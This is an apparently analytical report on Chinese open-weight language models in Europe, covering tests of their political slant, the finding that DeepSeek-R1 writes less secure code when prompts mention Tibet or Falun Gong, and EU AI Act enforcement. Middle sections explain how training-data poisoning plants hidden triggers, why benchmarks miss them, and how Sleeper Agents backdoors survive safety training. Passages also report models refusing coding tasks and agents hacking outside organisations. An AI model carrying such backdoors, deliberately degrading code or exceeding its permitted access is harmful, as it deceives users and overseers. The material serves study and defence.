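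An updated or replacement model can be worse than the one before it. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) described China Media Project research that found tighter control in DeepSeek's R1 within months of its release. The French government's digital directorate runs Albert, a platform through which ministries can use language models, and planned to replace Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder with DeepSeek V4 Flash there at the end of October. Mendès France (2026), in *Le « prompt power » chinois, épisode 2*, asked both models the twenty key questions in French, twenty times each. Qwen3-Coder repeated the official line or refused in 28% of its answers, and DeepSeek did so in 86%. In 166 of its 400 answers, DeepSeek stated a falsehood or propaganda outright.

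The directorate warns users about censorship in DeepSeek and recommends the model only for programming. But on 17 programming tasks that involved sensitive subjects, DeepSeek refused or inserted the Chinese government's position 58% of the time. When Mendès France asked for a web component showing suspected detention camps in Xinjiang, DeepSeek never wrote one in 15 attempts. Most government software doesn't involve such subjects, so the 58% figure is weak evidence about how useful DeepSeek is for ordinary work such as building a tax form.

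In early June, the French Treasury gave about a hundred staff an assistant based on a Qwen model. After several of them reported slanted answers about China, the Treasury ended the trial on 23 June and switched to a Mistral model the next day, according to Clubic's *IA chinoise : Bercy stoppe un test après des réponses jugées biaisées* (2026).

### Answers about the war in Ukraine

Estonia's foreign intelligence service found slant in DeepSeek's answers about Bucha, the town near Kyiv where Russian troops killed civilians in 2022. According to an article for the think tank CEPA, the model's response mentioned international concerns only vaguely and added, unprompted, that China had consistently supported peace and dialogue. On Estonian topics, the answers became more evasive as the questions got closer to the present (UnderReported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship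 Globally*). DeepSeek's answers also described Chinese technology as safe and left out documented cases of hacking.

These examples show that DeepSeek can answer this way, but not how often it does. Mendès France's test includes one count, in which DeepSeek was asked twenty times whether the Russian army had committed war crimes in Ukraine. It answered no six times and never answered yes.

The language of the question also affects the answers. The non-profit Policy Genome put seven questions about the war to six models from different countries. DeepSeek's answers in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points or introduced misleading details. This could affect the many Russian speakers in Estonia and Latvia, and testing only in English would not have revealed it.

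### Why a French model denies the camps

*Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026), the third part of his series, tests models that European organisations offer. He collected 4,409 answers in late October and published the results on 7 November. In 69 of 70 answers to questions in Chinese about the camps in Xinjiang, Mistral Medium denied that the camps exist. It did so in none of ten answers in French and English. American models did so in 2 of 138 answers.

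In only ten answers, a model that denied the camps a quarter of the time would still produce no denials about one time in 18. But chance can't explain the gap between none in ten and 69 in 70.

Mistral is French and no Chinese regulator approves its models, so there must be some other cause. One candidate is the Chinese-language text that every large model learns from. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a large public collection of training text for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the collection's Chinese-language text and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share was between about 3% and 24%.

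Waight and colleagues then trained Llama 2, an open-weight Meta model with little Chinese in its original training data, on some of this material. After only 6,400 scripted articles, its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Commercial American models also give answers more favourable to the Chinese government when people use them in Chinese. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o's Chinese answer was more favourable than its English one 84% of the time, and Claude Opus's 88.2%. If language had no effect, we would expect about 50%.

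This explains a friendlier tone in Chinese, but probably not denials in 69 of 70 answers. The American companies presumably trained on much of the same Chinese web text, and their models almost never denied the camps. Either Mistral did less to correct its model's Chinese answers after training, or it used some training material the American companies did not.

Amália, a model funded by the Portuguese state, suggests what that material might be. Its developers had DeepSeek generate some of the safety data and used an Alibaba tool to filter them. On questions about the camps, the Uyghurs, Mao and the shootings of June 1989, Amália wrongly said no in 26 of 36 answers. EuroLLM, the European model that the developers built Amália from, did so in none of its 36 answers. The later training must have caused the change, and the DeepSeek data are the obvious candidate, but the developers changed other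 things too. They could test whether those data were the cause by repeating the training without them.

Mistral's newest model, Large 4, also refused in Chinese to write a tribute to the victims of 1989, and sometimes cited Chinese law. Newspapers don't contain chatbot refusals, so the model appears to have learned this from another chatbot's answers, though the refusals don't prove it. In a test by Meta's Oversight Board, the American model Llama 4 Maverick refused to write a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and mentioned that such criticism might be illegal in China.

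Another lead comes from the small French site Le Recul, whose *Mistral héberge désormais un modèle chinois* reports that Mistral's flagship has used a Chinese architecture since December 2025. But an architecture only specifies how a model calculates, and it contains no opinions until someone trains the weights. Mistral did not reply to Mendès France's questions, so the cause is unconfirmed. The most likely explanation seems to be training on answers from Chinese models, with little checking of the Chinese output.

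A problem that appears only in Chinese hardly affects a French civil servant who works in French, but it shows that testers can't infer a model's slant from its developer's nationality or from its answers in one language. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) similarly found that, on such subjects, six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the answer in Chinese.

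### Hosting and retraining against slant

Running the model locally does not remove a slant in the weights, and it can make the answers worse. Colville and colleagues compared the downloadable Kimi K2 Thinking with the version on Moonshot's international website. The downloaded model repeated the Chinese government's positions on Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. The online version, which could search the web, gave balanced answers to some of the same questions and cited sources such as Human Rights Watch. On others, it began to answer before a filter replaced the text with a refusal.

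Renting the model from a European company makes no difference by itself either. The French provider OVHcloud offers Qwen 3.5, and Mendès France found that the model repeated Chinese state positions or refused to answer in 77% of its English responses and 44% of its French ones.

One result in the other direction comes from *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which compared answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed clearly from those of a group of mostly Western models, but the answers from the copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. Hosting a model elsewhere does not change it, so Amazon presumably ran a different version or added instructions or filters. Such measures do seem to help. The Swiss company Infomaniak, whose assistant runs partly on Qwen, says that it uses instructions, filters and checks against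 Wikipedia, and the assistant answered correctly in Mendès France's few tests.

Fine-tuning helps somewhat, but the retrained models that Colville and colleagues tested all kept some of the slant. For example, when asked about the islands that Japan calls Senkaku, a model that the Japanese company Abeja built on Qwen2.5 acknowledged Japanese control. When the researchers added the Chinese name, Diaoyu, the model answered that the islands had been Chinese territory since ancient times. A Malaysian model based on DeepSeek gave a balanced history of Taiwan, but it repeated the official Chinese position when the question contained a stray apostrophe. Compressing a retrained model can also bring the slant back, so an organisation should test the compressed version it will use.

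Retraining can add new slants as well. According to Lingua Sinica, one Indian version of DeepSeek refused to answer questions about Prime Minister Modi.

Somebody who has the weights may be able to make a more precise repair. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a pattern of internal numbers in Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 associated with alignment to the Chinese government. The researchers strengthened and weakened the pattern while asking 30 neutral questions about Tiananmen, Tibet and similar subjects. Weakening one pattern would take far less computing power than retraining a model, but it is less clear that it would restore facts that the model has learned to leave out or never learned.

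### Less secure code

A reader who knows the subject can spot a slanted answer about Taiwan, but a flaw in a thousand lines of code is much harder to notice. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when the request mentioned subjects that are sensitive in Beijing. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 programming tasks, which the company combined with 121 descriptions of the customer. One description was of an industrial control system in Tibet, and others mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. The descriptions had no bearing on the tasks. CrowdStrike sent each combination five times, and another language model graded the code.

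Without any such description, 19% of DeepSeek's answers contained serious flaws. That was not a bad starting rate, since a Western open model's was 16%, according to Lawfare. When the prompt mentioned the control system in Tibet, DeepSeek's rate rose to 27.2%, or about one more insecure program in every twelve requests. This is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds to "almost 50%".

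Each combination produced only 250 answers (50 tasks, five times each). If the 19% is also based on 250 answers, the observed difference of 8.2 points is only slightly larger than its margin of error, which is about 7 points by the formula from the earlier discussion of test scores. With 121 descriptions, about three would show an increase larger than that margin by chance alone. The Tibet example is presumably one of the largest effects, since CrowdStrike advertises an increase of "up to 50%", so it probably overstates the typical effect. But the company also found significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong more generally, and a pattern across related words is harder to explain by chance.

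The grading adds some doubt. A model graded the code, and its grades matched a human's in 91% of 85 sampled cases. Random grading mistakes would not create a difference between cases that mention Tibet and cases that don't, but the model could have graded code more harshly when it contained politically charged names.

CrowdStrike sells security products and benefits when people worry about insecure code, but it considers deliberate sabotage unlikely. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour changes how it behaves elsewhere. DeepSeek may have trained R1 to respond negatively to Falun Gong as a political subject, and this may have made the model worse at anything connected with the name. R1 also refused 45% of the coding requests for Falun Gong, sometimes after working out a full plan for the program.

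*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that such side effects can depend on context. Researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 further on mixtures of insecure code and harmless examples. The model seemed fine on ordinary questions, however much insecure code they had used. When an instruction about coding came first, it gave harmful answers, and it gave more of them when the mixture had contained more insecure code. An accident of training could therefore produce an effect like the one CrowdStrike reported, though nobody has shown that this happened to R1.

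#### Attempts to repeat the result

In gersonkroiz's LessWrong post *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code using innocuous trigger words*, independent testers could not reproduce the effect and warned that their own approach might be to blame. A commenter who examined the data concluded that R1 wrote insecure code about 85% of the time even without the sensitive words. That is more than four times CrowdStrike's 19% for the same model, so the two teams must have used very different tasks or standards. A baseline of 85% also leaves little room for an increase. The failed attempt therefore weakens the original result but does not refute it.

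The consultancy Booz Allen has tested newer models for a related effect, including Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 (OECD, *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns*, 2026). These models wrote significantly more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code* describes up to 15 repeats of the key tests, prompts in English and Mandarin, and a control in which the prompts referred to Russia. This design is more careful in some respects, but it tests a different trigger, so it does not confirm that the word "Tibet" affects the newer models. Booz Allen is also a large contractor to the US government, which is trying to discourage the use of Chinese models.

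A European ministry would want to know how the models respond when a prompt mentions, for example, the European Commission or the Lithuanian government. There seems to be no published test of this. The JRC could run one in a few days with the models it already has.

#### Local use and fine-tuning

Running the model locally does not solve this problem, because CrowdStrike found it in the published weights, which it tested without DeepSeek's app or website. Local use does let an organisation control the standing instructions the model receives, so it can leave out who the customer is without any drawback. Names in the program's files may still act as triggers.

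Whether fine-tuning removes the effect is unknown. CrowdStrike also tested a distilled model, a version of Llama trained on R1's answers, and its bias was often more extreme, so further training can evidently pass the effect on. Checking all AI-written code for flaws is the better protection. It would also catch the flaws in the 19% of answers that were insecure with no sensitive word in the request, which outnumber the additional insecure answers linked to sensitive words by more than two to one.

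### Deliberate backdoors

The effect CrowdStrike found would be of little use to a spy, because R1 still wrote secure code for the Tibetan control system most of the time. Someone planting a backdoor would want it to work reliably. For example, a model could normally write good code but insert a particular vulnerability whenever the request contains a certain phrase.

An attacker can plant such a backdoor through training data by writing documents in which the trigger always comes just before the unwanted behaviour. The model learns to produce that behaviour after the trigger, while its behaviour on text without the trigger stays the same.

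Surprisingly few documents are enough to plant a hidden fault in a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a short trigger and ended in gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. The effect was not weakened by clean text, although the largest model had seen more than twenty times as much of it as the smallest. The poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

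The experiment needed only 250 documents to teach a model to produce gibberish. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be infeasible for an outsider when a model trains on trillions of words. Anyone can put 250 web pages online, but getting them into a company's training data is harder. Gibberish is also simple to teach, and the experiment does not show that 250 documents could make a model with 3 trillion parameters write subtly vulnerable code. A developer that wanted a backdoor in its own model could add as many documents as it needed, since it controls all the training data.

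Clean data might even help the attacker. A model trained on bad examples with the trigger and good ones without it could learn to misbehave only when the trigger is present. A company that mixes data from many sources might create a backdoor this way, even if each batch looked harmless in testing.

#### Why ordinary tests miss them

A benchmark measures behaviour on the questions it contains. If none of them includes the trigger, a model with a backdoor gets the same score as one without. For a trigger that turns up by chance in a share *p* of prompts, the probability that *n* random prompts include it at least once is

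*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If a trigger appears in one prompt per million, a test of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. A deliberate trigger would be much rarer. If it were three particular words in a row, from a vocabulary of 100,000, there would be 10¹⁵ possible combinations, too many to find it by guessing. A tester who happened to hit the trigger would also have to recognise the result as more than an ordinary mistake.

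The lack of a known case is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. So many people have used and examined the Chinese models that a crude backdoor with a common trigger is unlikely, but they could easily have missed a rare trigger known to only a few people. Planting a backdoor would also be a considerable risk for a developer, because it could never withdraw the evidence from copies already downloaded, and one proven case would probably destroy its business abroad. The Chinese state might value the access more than the company's sales, though, so this risk makes a backdoor less likely but does not rule one out.

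#### What users can do about a possible backdoor

Running a model locally does not remove a backdoor, but it limits some of the damage. A model on a machine with no network connection cannot send files to anyone. That protection does not cover code the model writes if programmers copy it into a system connected to the internet. If the model reads emails or web pages, an attacker can also set off the backdoor without access to the machine by putting the trigger in one of them.

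Fine-tuning does not reliably remove hidden faults. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived the usual safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. When the researchers trained the models on examples meant to provoke bad behaviour, some responded more precisely to the real trigger, which made the behaviour harder to detect. Training against the exact trigger would probably work, but the owner of a downloaded model has no way of knowing that trigger.

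Organisations doing sensitive work are therefore safer assuming that a backdoor is possible and restricting what the model can do. They can withhold passwords the model doesn't need, have people approve important actions, and have the code it writes reviewed by a model from an unrelated developer. The same precautions make sense for American and European models, since an outsider can poison their training data too.

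## Could the tests lead to restrictions under EU law?

ENISA and the JRC cannot restrict a model themselves, and no official has presented their tests as enforcement of the AI Act. National authorities enforce most of the Act, but the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, as JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains. A test result could still prompt the Commission's AI Office to open a case, but the Office would then need its own legal ground. Its strongest measures are also poorly suited to a model that people have already downloaded.

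### How a finding could reach the AI Office

The most direct route is for the JRC to pass its results to the AI Office, since both belong to the Commission. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the JRC worked closely with the Office, coordinating a pool of outside experts to work out when a model might pose systemic risks. That work informed the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on who has to comply with the rules. ENISA could also share its results, though the Action Plan keeps the testing platform planned by ENISA and the JRC separate from compliance evaluations.

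The tests could also lead to restrictions through the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert has to set out the facts and the reasons, and the panel may include information that it gathered on its own initiative. The panel could therefore use a published JRC report, even if the JRC did not intend it for that purpose.

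Companies that build products on a model can also complain about its developer, but only for a breach of the developer's duties. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks for their identity, their reasons and, where possible, evidence. If a software company complained only that the Chinese model it uses had done badly in ENISA's tests, the complaint would probably fail, because no rule requires a model to do well in them.

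### What the Act requires of a Chinese developer

The rules apply to developers outside the EU if they place a model on the EU market, which includes offering it for download, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. According to the same FAQ, the rules normally cover a language model trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Training the large Chinese models took far more than that.

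| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model, open-source | Model with systemic risk, open-source or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | yes | no | yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | yes | no | yes |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | yes | yes | yes |
| Public summary of the training content | yes | yes | yes |
| Authorised representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | yes | no | yes |
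| Risk evaluation and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | no | no | yes |

The first four duties come from Article 53, which also defines the exemption for open-source models. For a model to qualify, its licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute it, and the developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The MIT License that DeepSeek chose for V4.1-Flash meets the first condition, but a licence that forbade commercial use would not.

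An exempt developer must still publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, using a template from the AI Office. This is probably the most awkward duty for the Chinese companies, most of which disclose little about their data. The JRC couldn't use a summary to check for doctored text, but failing to publish one would be the simplest breach for the Office to pursue because it would be easy to prove.

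The authorised representative is a person or company in the EU that acts for a foreign developer. Article 54 requires the representative to check that the documentation exists, keep a copy for ten years and answer the authorities' questions. It must also resign and tell the AI Office if it believes the developer is breaking the rules. Because the exemption also covers the duty to appoint a representative, the AI Office may have no contact in the EU for an ordinary Chinese open-source model.

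Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against intruders. Some of these duties make little sense once the weights are public, because nobody needs to steal them and the developer will rarely hear about incidents on other people's computers.

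Developers who placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This later deadline applies to DeepSeek-R1 and the first Kimi K2, but not to any of the models from 2026.

### Working out the training compute

Much therefore depends on whether a model counts as having systemic risk. Under Article 51, it does if it has "high impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that it has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. A common estimate is

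*training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens*

For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more operations per parameter. Only the active parameters count, meaning those the model uses for a given token.

Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2, from 2025, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens:

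*6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴*

This is about 30% of the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B provides a check on the formula. It uses all 405 billion parameters for every token and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, the same figure Meta published.

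Llama 3.1's training compute is almost four times the threshold and Kimi K2's is well below it, although Kimi K2 is the more capable model. Compute was a reasonable proxy for ability when most developers trained in similar ways, but a threshold based on it now favours developers who train more efficiently. The Commission can change the threshold to reflect such gains in efficiency.

Newer models are probably closer to the threshold. Kimi K3 has about three times as many parameters as Kimi K2. If it uses the same share of them for each token as Kimi K2, or 96 billion, it would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, only slightly more than Kimi K2 was trained on. The Act counts training cumulatively, so the large amount of later training that turned K3 into K3.1 Pro would also count. K3.1 Pro could easily be over 10²⁵, but this estimate rests on an assumed number of active parameters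 and is no substitute for Moonshot's own figures.

A developer whose model crosses the threshold has to notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that this argument has to rest on the model's capabilities. That argument would be hard to make for a model that can take over a simulated company network.

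### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model whatever its compute. Recital 111, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, describes such decisions as a complement to the threshold. Under Article 52, the Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. The developer must then wait six months before requesting a reassessment.

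Annex XIII lists what the Commission has to take into account:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computing power used in training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including how independently the model works and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
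- the number of registered end-users.

The two criteria about users work badly for a downloaded model, because people who run it on their own machines don't register with anyone. Moonshot could have a hundred registered business customers in the EU while thousands of companies ran its weights. Download counts aren't a reliable substitute, since one company may download a file fifty times and another may get its copy from someone else.

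The JRC's and ENISA's results would fit under the criterion on benchmarks and evaluations. If ENISA found that a model could attack a simulated network from start to finish without help, that would be directly relevant to the model's autonomy and use of tools. The Commission wouldn't have to wait for ENISA, because the UK and US institutes have already published results of this kind for Kimi K3.

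Findings about political slant would be harder to use. The Act's definition of systemic risk, which the European Commission quotes in a footnote to the Action Plan, covers harm to public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. But the risk has to be specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, and a small, weak model can repeat Beijing's line on Taiwan just as well as a large one. The duties for ordinary models don't require balanced answers either. Someone could argue that slanted answers at a large enough scale amount to manipulation of the public, which the Code of Practice treats as a possible systemic risk, but that case would be much less straightforward than one about hacking.

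### The powers in force since August

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to use the following powers, roughly in this order.

1. It asks for documents and information. Article 91 covers the documentation that the developer has to keep and anything else needed to assess compliance. The Office can hold an informal dialogue first.
2. It evaluates the model. Under Article 92, it can do this if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate the systemic risks of a model that already counts as having them. It has to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work.
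3. The Commission asks for changes. Article 93 lets it request compliance or safety measures, or ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can instead offer commitments on systemic risks, which the Commission can make binding.
4. The Commission imposes a fine. Article 101 sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently, for example by breaking the rules, giving misleading information, refusing access or ignoring a requested measure.

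The €15 million is the higher figure for every company with a turnover below €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €100 million, it equals 15% of its turnover. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

An evaluation by the JRC or ENISA cannot simply replace step 2. The Commission can demand safety measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern". So even if the JRC had found something alarming in October, the AI Office would still have to classify the model as having systemic risk, consult the Board and carry out a formal evaluation. It could reuse the JRC's tasks and software, which would save a lot of time.

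Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, the procedural rules of 20 July, lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights, its source code, the computers on which the developer hosts it and, if necessary, everything the developer's own employees can see. The Commission can also have the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. For an open-weight model, the main gain would be access to the developer's hosted service, which may run a different version from the published one.

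In urgent cases, the same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings for a fine. This requires both a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and an apparent breach of the Act. The Commission therefore could not use this measure if the developer had done everything the Act required, however good the model was at hacking.

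### Copies that nobody can recall

If the Commission asked Moonshot to withdraw Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot could delete the download page and stop serving European customers within a day. But a hospital in Lyon with the weights on its own server would still have a working copy. Article 93 is addressed to developers and does not require users to delete their copies.

A recall goes further than a withdrawal because it means getting back or disabling what is already in use. This is practically impossible, and Özcan and colleagues conclude that current governance frameworks are not equipped for the resulting risks.

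A withdrawal could still have some effect. European cloud companies would probably stop offering the model, and public bodies would find it hard to justify buying services based on it. The hospital would get no more updates from Moonshot. But these effects all fall on people who obey the law, while a criminal group would keep its copy or download one from a site outside the EU.

The Commission has much more influence before the weights are published. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it published the weights, and Zhipu held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks. A request during such a period to delay publication could keep the weights from spreading. But two weeks is very little time for the AI Office, since a developer facing a fine gets at least 21 days just to reply to the preliminary findings. Only the urgent measure seems fast enough, and the Commission can use it only if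 there is an apparent breach.

So the rules can probably do more to influence a developer's next model than to fix one it has already released. A developer that wants European business customers has some reason to test its next release more carefully if the Commission has designated the current one. But a company that gives its weights away may earn too little in Europe to care.

### Have the Chinese developers signed up to anything?

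The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It has three chapters, according to the law firm Sidley's page *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers, and the one on safety and security is only for those whose models have systemic risk. A developer that doesn't sign has to prove its compliance another way. It also can't point to commitments under the Code, which the Commission has to take into account when it sets a fine.

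The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, but none of the large Chinese developers. Companies can join later, so the list may be out of date. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, according to the Commission press release in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, but signing it doesn't commit them to this code's safety chapter.

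Outsiders can't easily tell whether DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu or Alibaba has named an authorised representative. The representative has to show its mandate to the AI Office on request, but Article 54 doesn't require anyone to publish it. A company whose models all fell under the open-source exemption would not need a representative. Alibaba can't rely on the exemption for some of its largest models because it hasn't released their weights.

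The AI Office does not appear to have taken public action against any of the Chinese developers. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic the first test of the rules. The two companies' agents had hacked outside organisations. Requests for information need not become public, so the Office may have sent one to a Chinese developer privately.

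### When a European company takes on duties

A company that downloads a Chinese model and adapts it could in principle become the developer of a new model in the eyes of the law. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 draw the line at one third of the computing power that went into the original. For Kimi K2 that is about 10²⁴ operations. If a company trained the whole model further on a billion tokens of its own documents, it would use

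*6 × 32 billion × 1 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰*

or about one part in 15,500 of the original training. It would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to reach a third. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines substitute one third of a fixed threshold. For a model without systemic risk this is 3.3 × 10²², or about 170 billion tokens in this example, which is still far more than most companies own. A company that does cross the line has duties only for its own changes, such as documenting the data it added.

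The rule spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but the computing power used to modify a model is the wrong measure of how the change affects safety. Removing a model's refusals takes too little computing power to make anyone a new provider under the guidelines. The Centre for Future Generations warns about thousands of variants with their refusals removed, and nearly all of them would fall below the threshold.

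Hosting an unchanged model doesn't normally make a cloud company its provider, because the Act defines the provider as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. An exception applies when the developer's licence excludes the EU, as the Chinese company Tencent's does for several of its Hunyuan models. If a European company builds such a model into a product and sells it in the EU, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. It would then have to publish a summary of training data it has never seen, and it could also face trouble over the licence.

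A company that builds an application on a Chinese model also has duties for the application. For example, the European Commission notes that AI systems in critical infrastructure will count as high-risk and will have to meet their own cybersecurity requirements. These duties depend on what the application does, so switching to a French or American model would not remove them.

### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

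European authorities have acted against DeepSeek, but over its app and under data-protection law. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner found that the app was unlawfully sending users' data to China, because DeepSeek had not shown that the data would have protection there equivalent to the EU's. DeepSeek had not complied with her earlier request to withdraw the app or fix the problem, so she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content and left them to decide whether to remove it from their stores.

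Both cases concerned DeepSeek's service, not its model weights, and the reason for both decisions doesn't apply when an organisation runs the weights on its own computers. The cases therefore don't prove that DeepSeek's models are illegal in Europe.

Data-protection law still applies when an organisation runs a model locally instead of using the app, though. A ministry that feeds citizens' letters into a local model is responsible for handling them lawfully. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, also advised organisations using a model to check appropriately whether its developer trained it unlawfully on personal data. That check is hard to do well for the Chinese models because so little is known about their training data. A regulator could in theory object to the weights on this ground, as it could with many American models.

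The Italian case also suggests what the AI Office might face. A developer without staff or assets in the EU can deny that the law applies and ignore the fine. The Berlin commissioner got around this by turning to the app stores. Hugging Face could play a similar role for model weights, but removing a model there would end only one source of downloads and would not affect existing copies.

### The proposed revision of the Cybersecurity Act

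A different law might restrict Chinese models more effectively. In January 2026, the Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act, the law that sets out ENISA's tasks. The proposal includes rules on high-risk suppliers, which grew out of the long dispute over Huawei and ZTE equipment in mobile networks. The EU could identify countries that pose cybersecurity concerns and bar operators in critical sectors from using components in their most important systems if the suppliers are under those countries' control. Parliament and the member states have to agree on the proposal before it becomes law.

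The proposal mainly targets telecoms equipment and was not written with language models in mind. To apply it to an open-weight model, the EU would have to list China, decide that the system running the model is important enough, and treat the weights as a component from the Chinese developer. The last step is the most doubtful. A grid operator that buys a security product with Qwen inside has a supply chain that leads back to Alibaba. An operator that downloaded the weights two years ago and has retrained them since has no contract with Alibaba, gets no updates from it and sends it no data. However, the weights still came from Alibaba, and a backdoor could have survived the retraining.

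Such a ban would avoid the AI Act's problem with copies, because it would apply to the operator. A power company in Spain can remove a model from its control room without the cooperation of the developer in Hangzhou. The ban would not affect criminals or companies outside the critical sectors.

A restriction under the rules on high-risk suppliers would also depend much less on test results, because those rules are based on who controls the supplier and what a government could force it to do. Under the AI Act, good results from ENISA could help a developer, since that law covers what a model can do and whether its developer has met its duties. But the supplier rules could bar a power company from using a Chinese model even if the model passed every test that ENISA and the JRC have.

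## Should European organisations rely on Chinese open-weight models?

The Commission does not plan to use Chinese models in its daily work, but a fair number of European companies, universities and public bodies already use them. It is hard to say how many, because the available figures measure different things.

### How many organisations use them

Chinese models accounted for 17.1% of global downloads and American ones for 15.8%, according to research by MIT and Hugging Face that Seth Hays cites in an article for CEPA. Two years earlier, the American share was above 60%. Bloomberg reported in August that Chinese releases had the largest share of generative-model downloads on Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI's CFO says firms using Chinese AI models are risking security* (Constantin, 2026). Both findings are based on downloads, which are a poor measure of how many organisations use the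 models.

Hays also repeats an estimate by venture capitalists that as many as 80% of American AI start-ups rely on Chinese open-weight models. The figure is an impression, and start-ups are much more likely than banks or ministries to run their own model.

By contrast, a German survey found little use of Chinese models. Researchers working for Bitkom, the country's digital industry association, telephoned 603 companies with at least 20 employees between early July and mid-August. Of those that use AI, 2% used DeepSeek and 1% Qwen, compared with 76% for ChatGPT and 35% for Microsoft Copilot, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *KI-Modelle aus China?* (2026). None named Mistral. Even if all 603 companies used AI, 2% would be only about 12 companies, so the difference between DeepSeek and Qwen is too small to be meaningful.

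Bitkom asked which AI applications a company uses, so its figure misses models inside other products. For example, Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its programming tool Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that this became public only when an independent developer identified the base model. A German company that uses Cursor would probably not have thought to mention a Chinese model. The true share is presumably higher than Bitkom's figure, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

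The evidence on public bodies' use of Chinese models is limited to individual cases. Mendès France lists the university computing centre in Göttingen, which offers DeepSeek and six Qwen models through an AI service funded by the German research ministry. Mainz, Heidelberg and Czech public research institutions provide Qwen, GLM or Kimi. The French examples are the government's Albert platform and the Treasury's abandoned trial. Nobody has published a count of the French officials who use a Chinese model.

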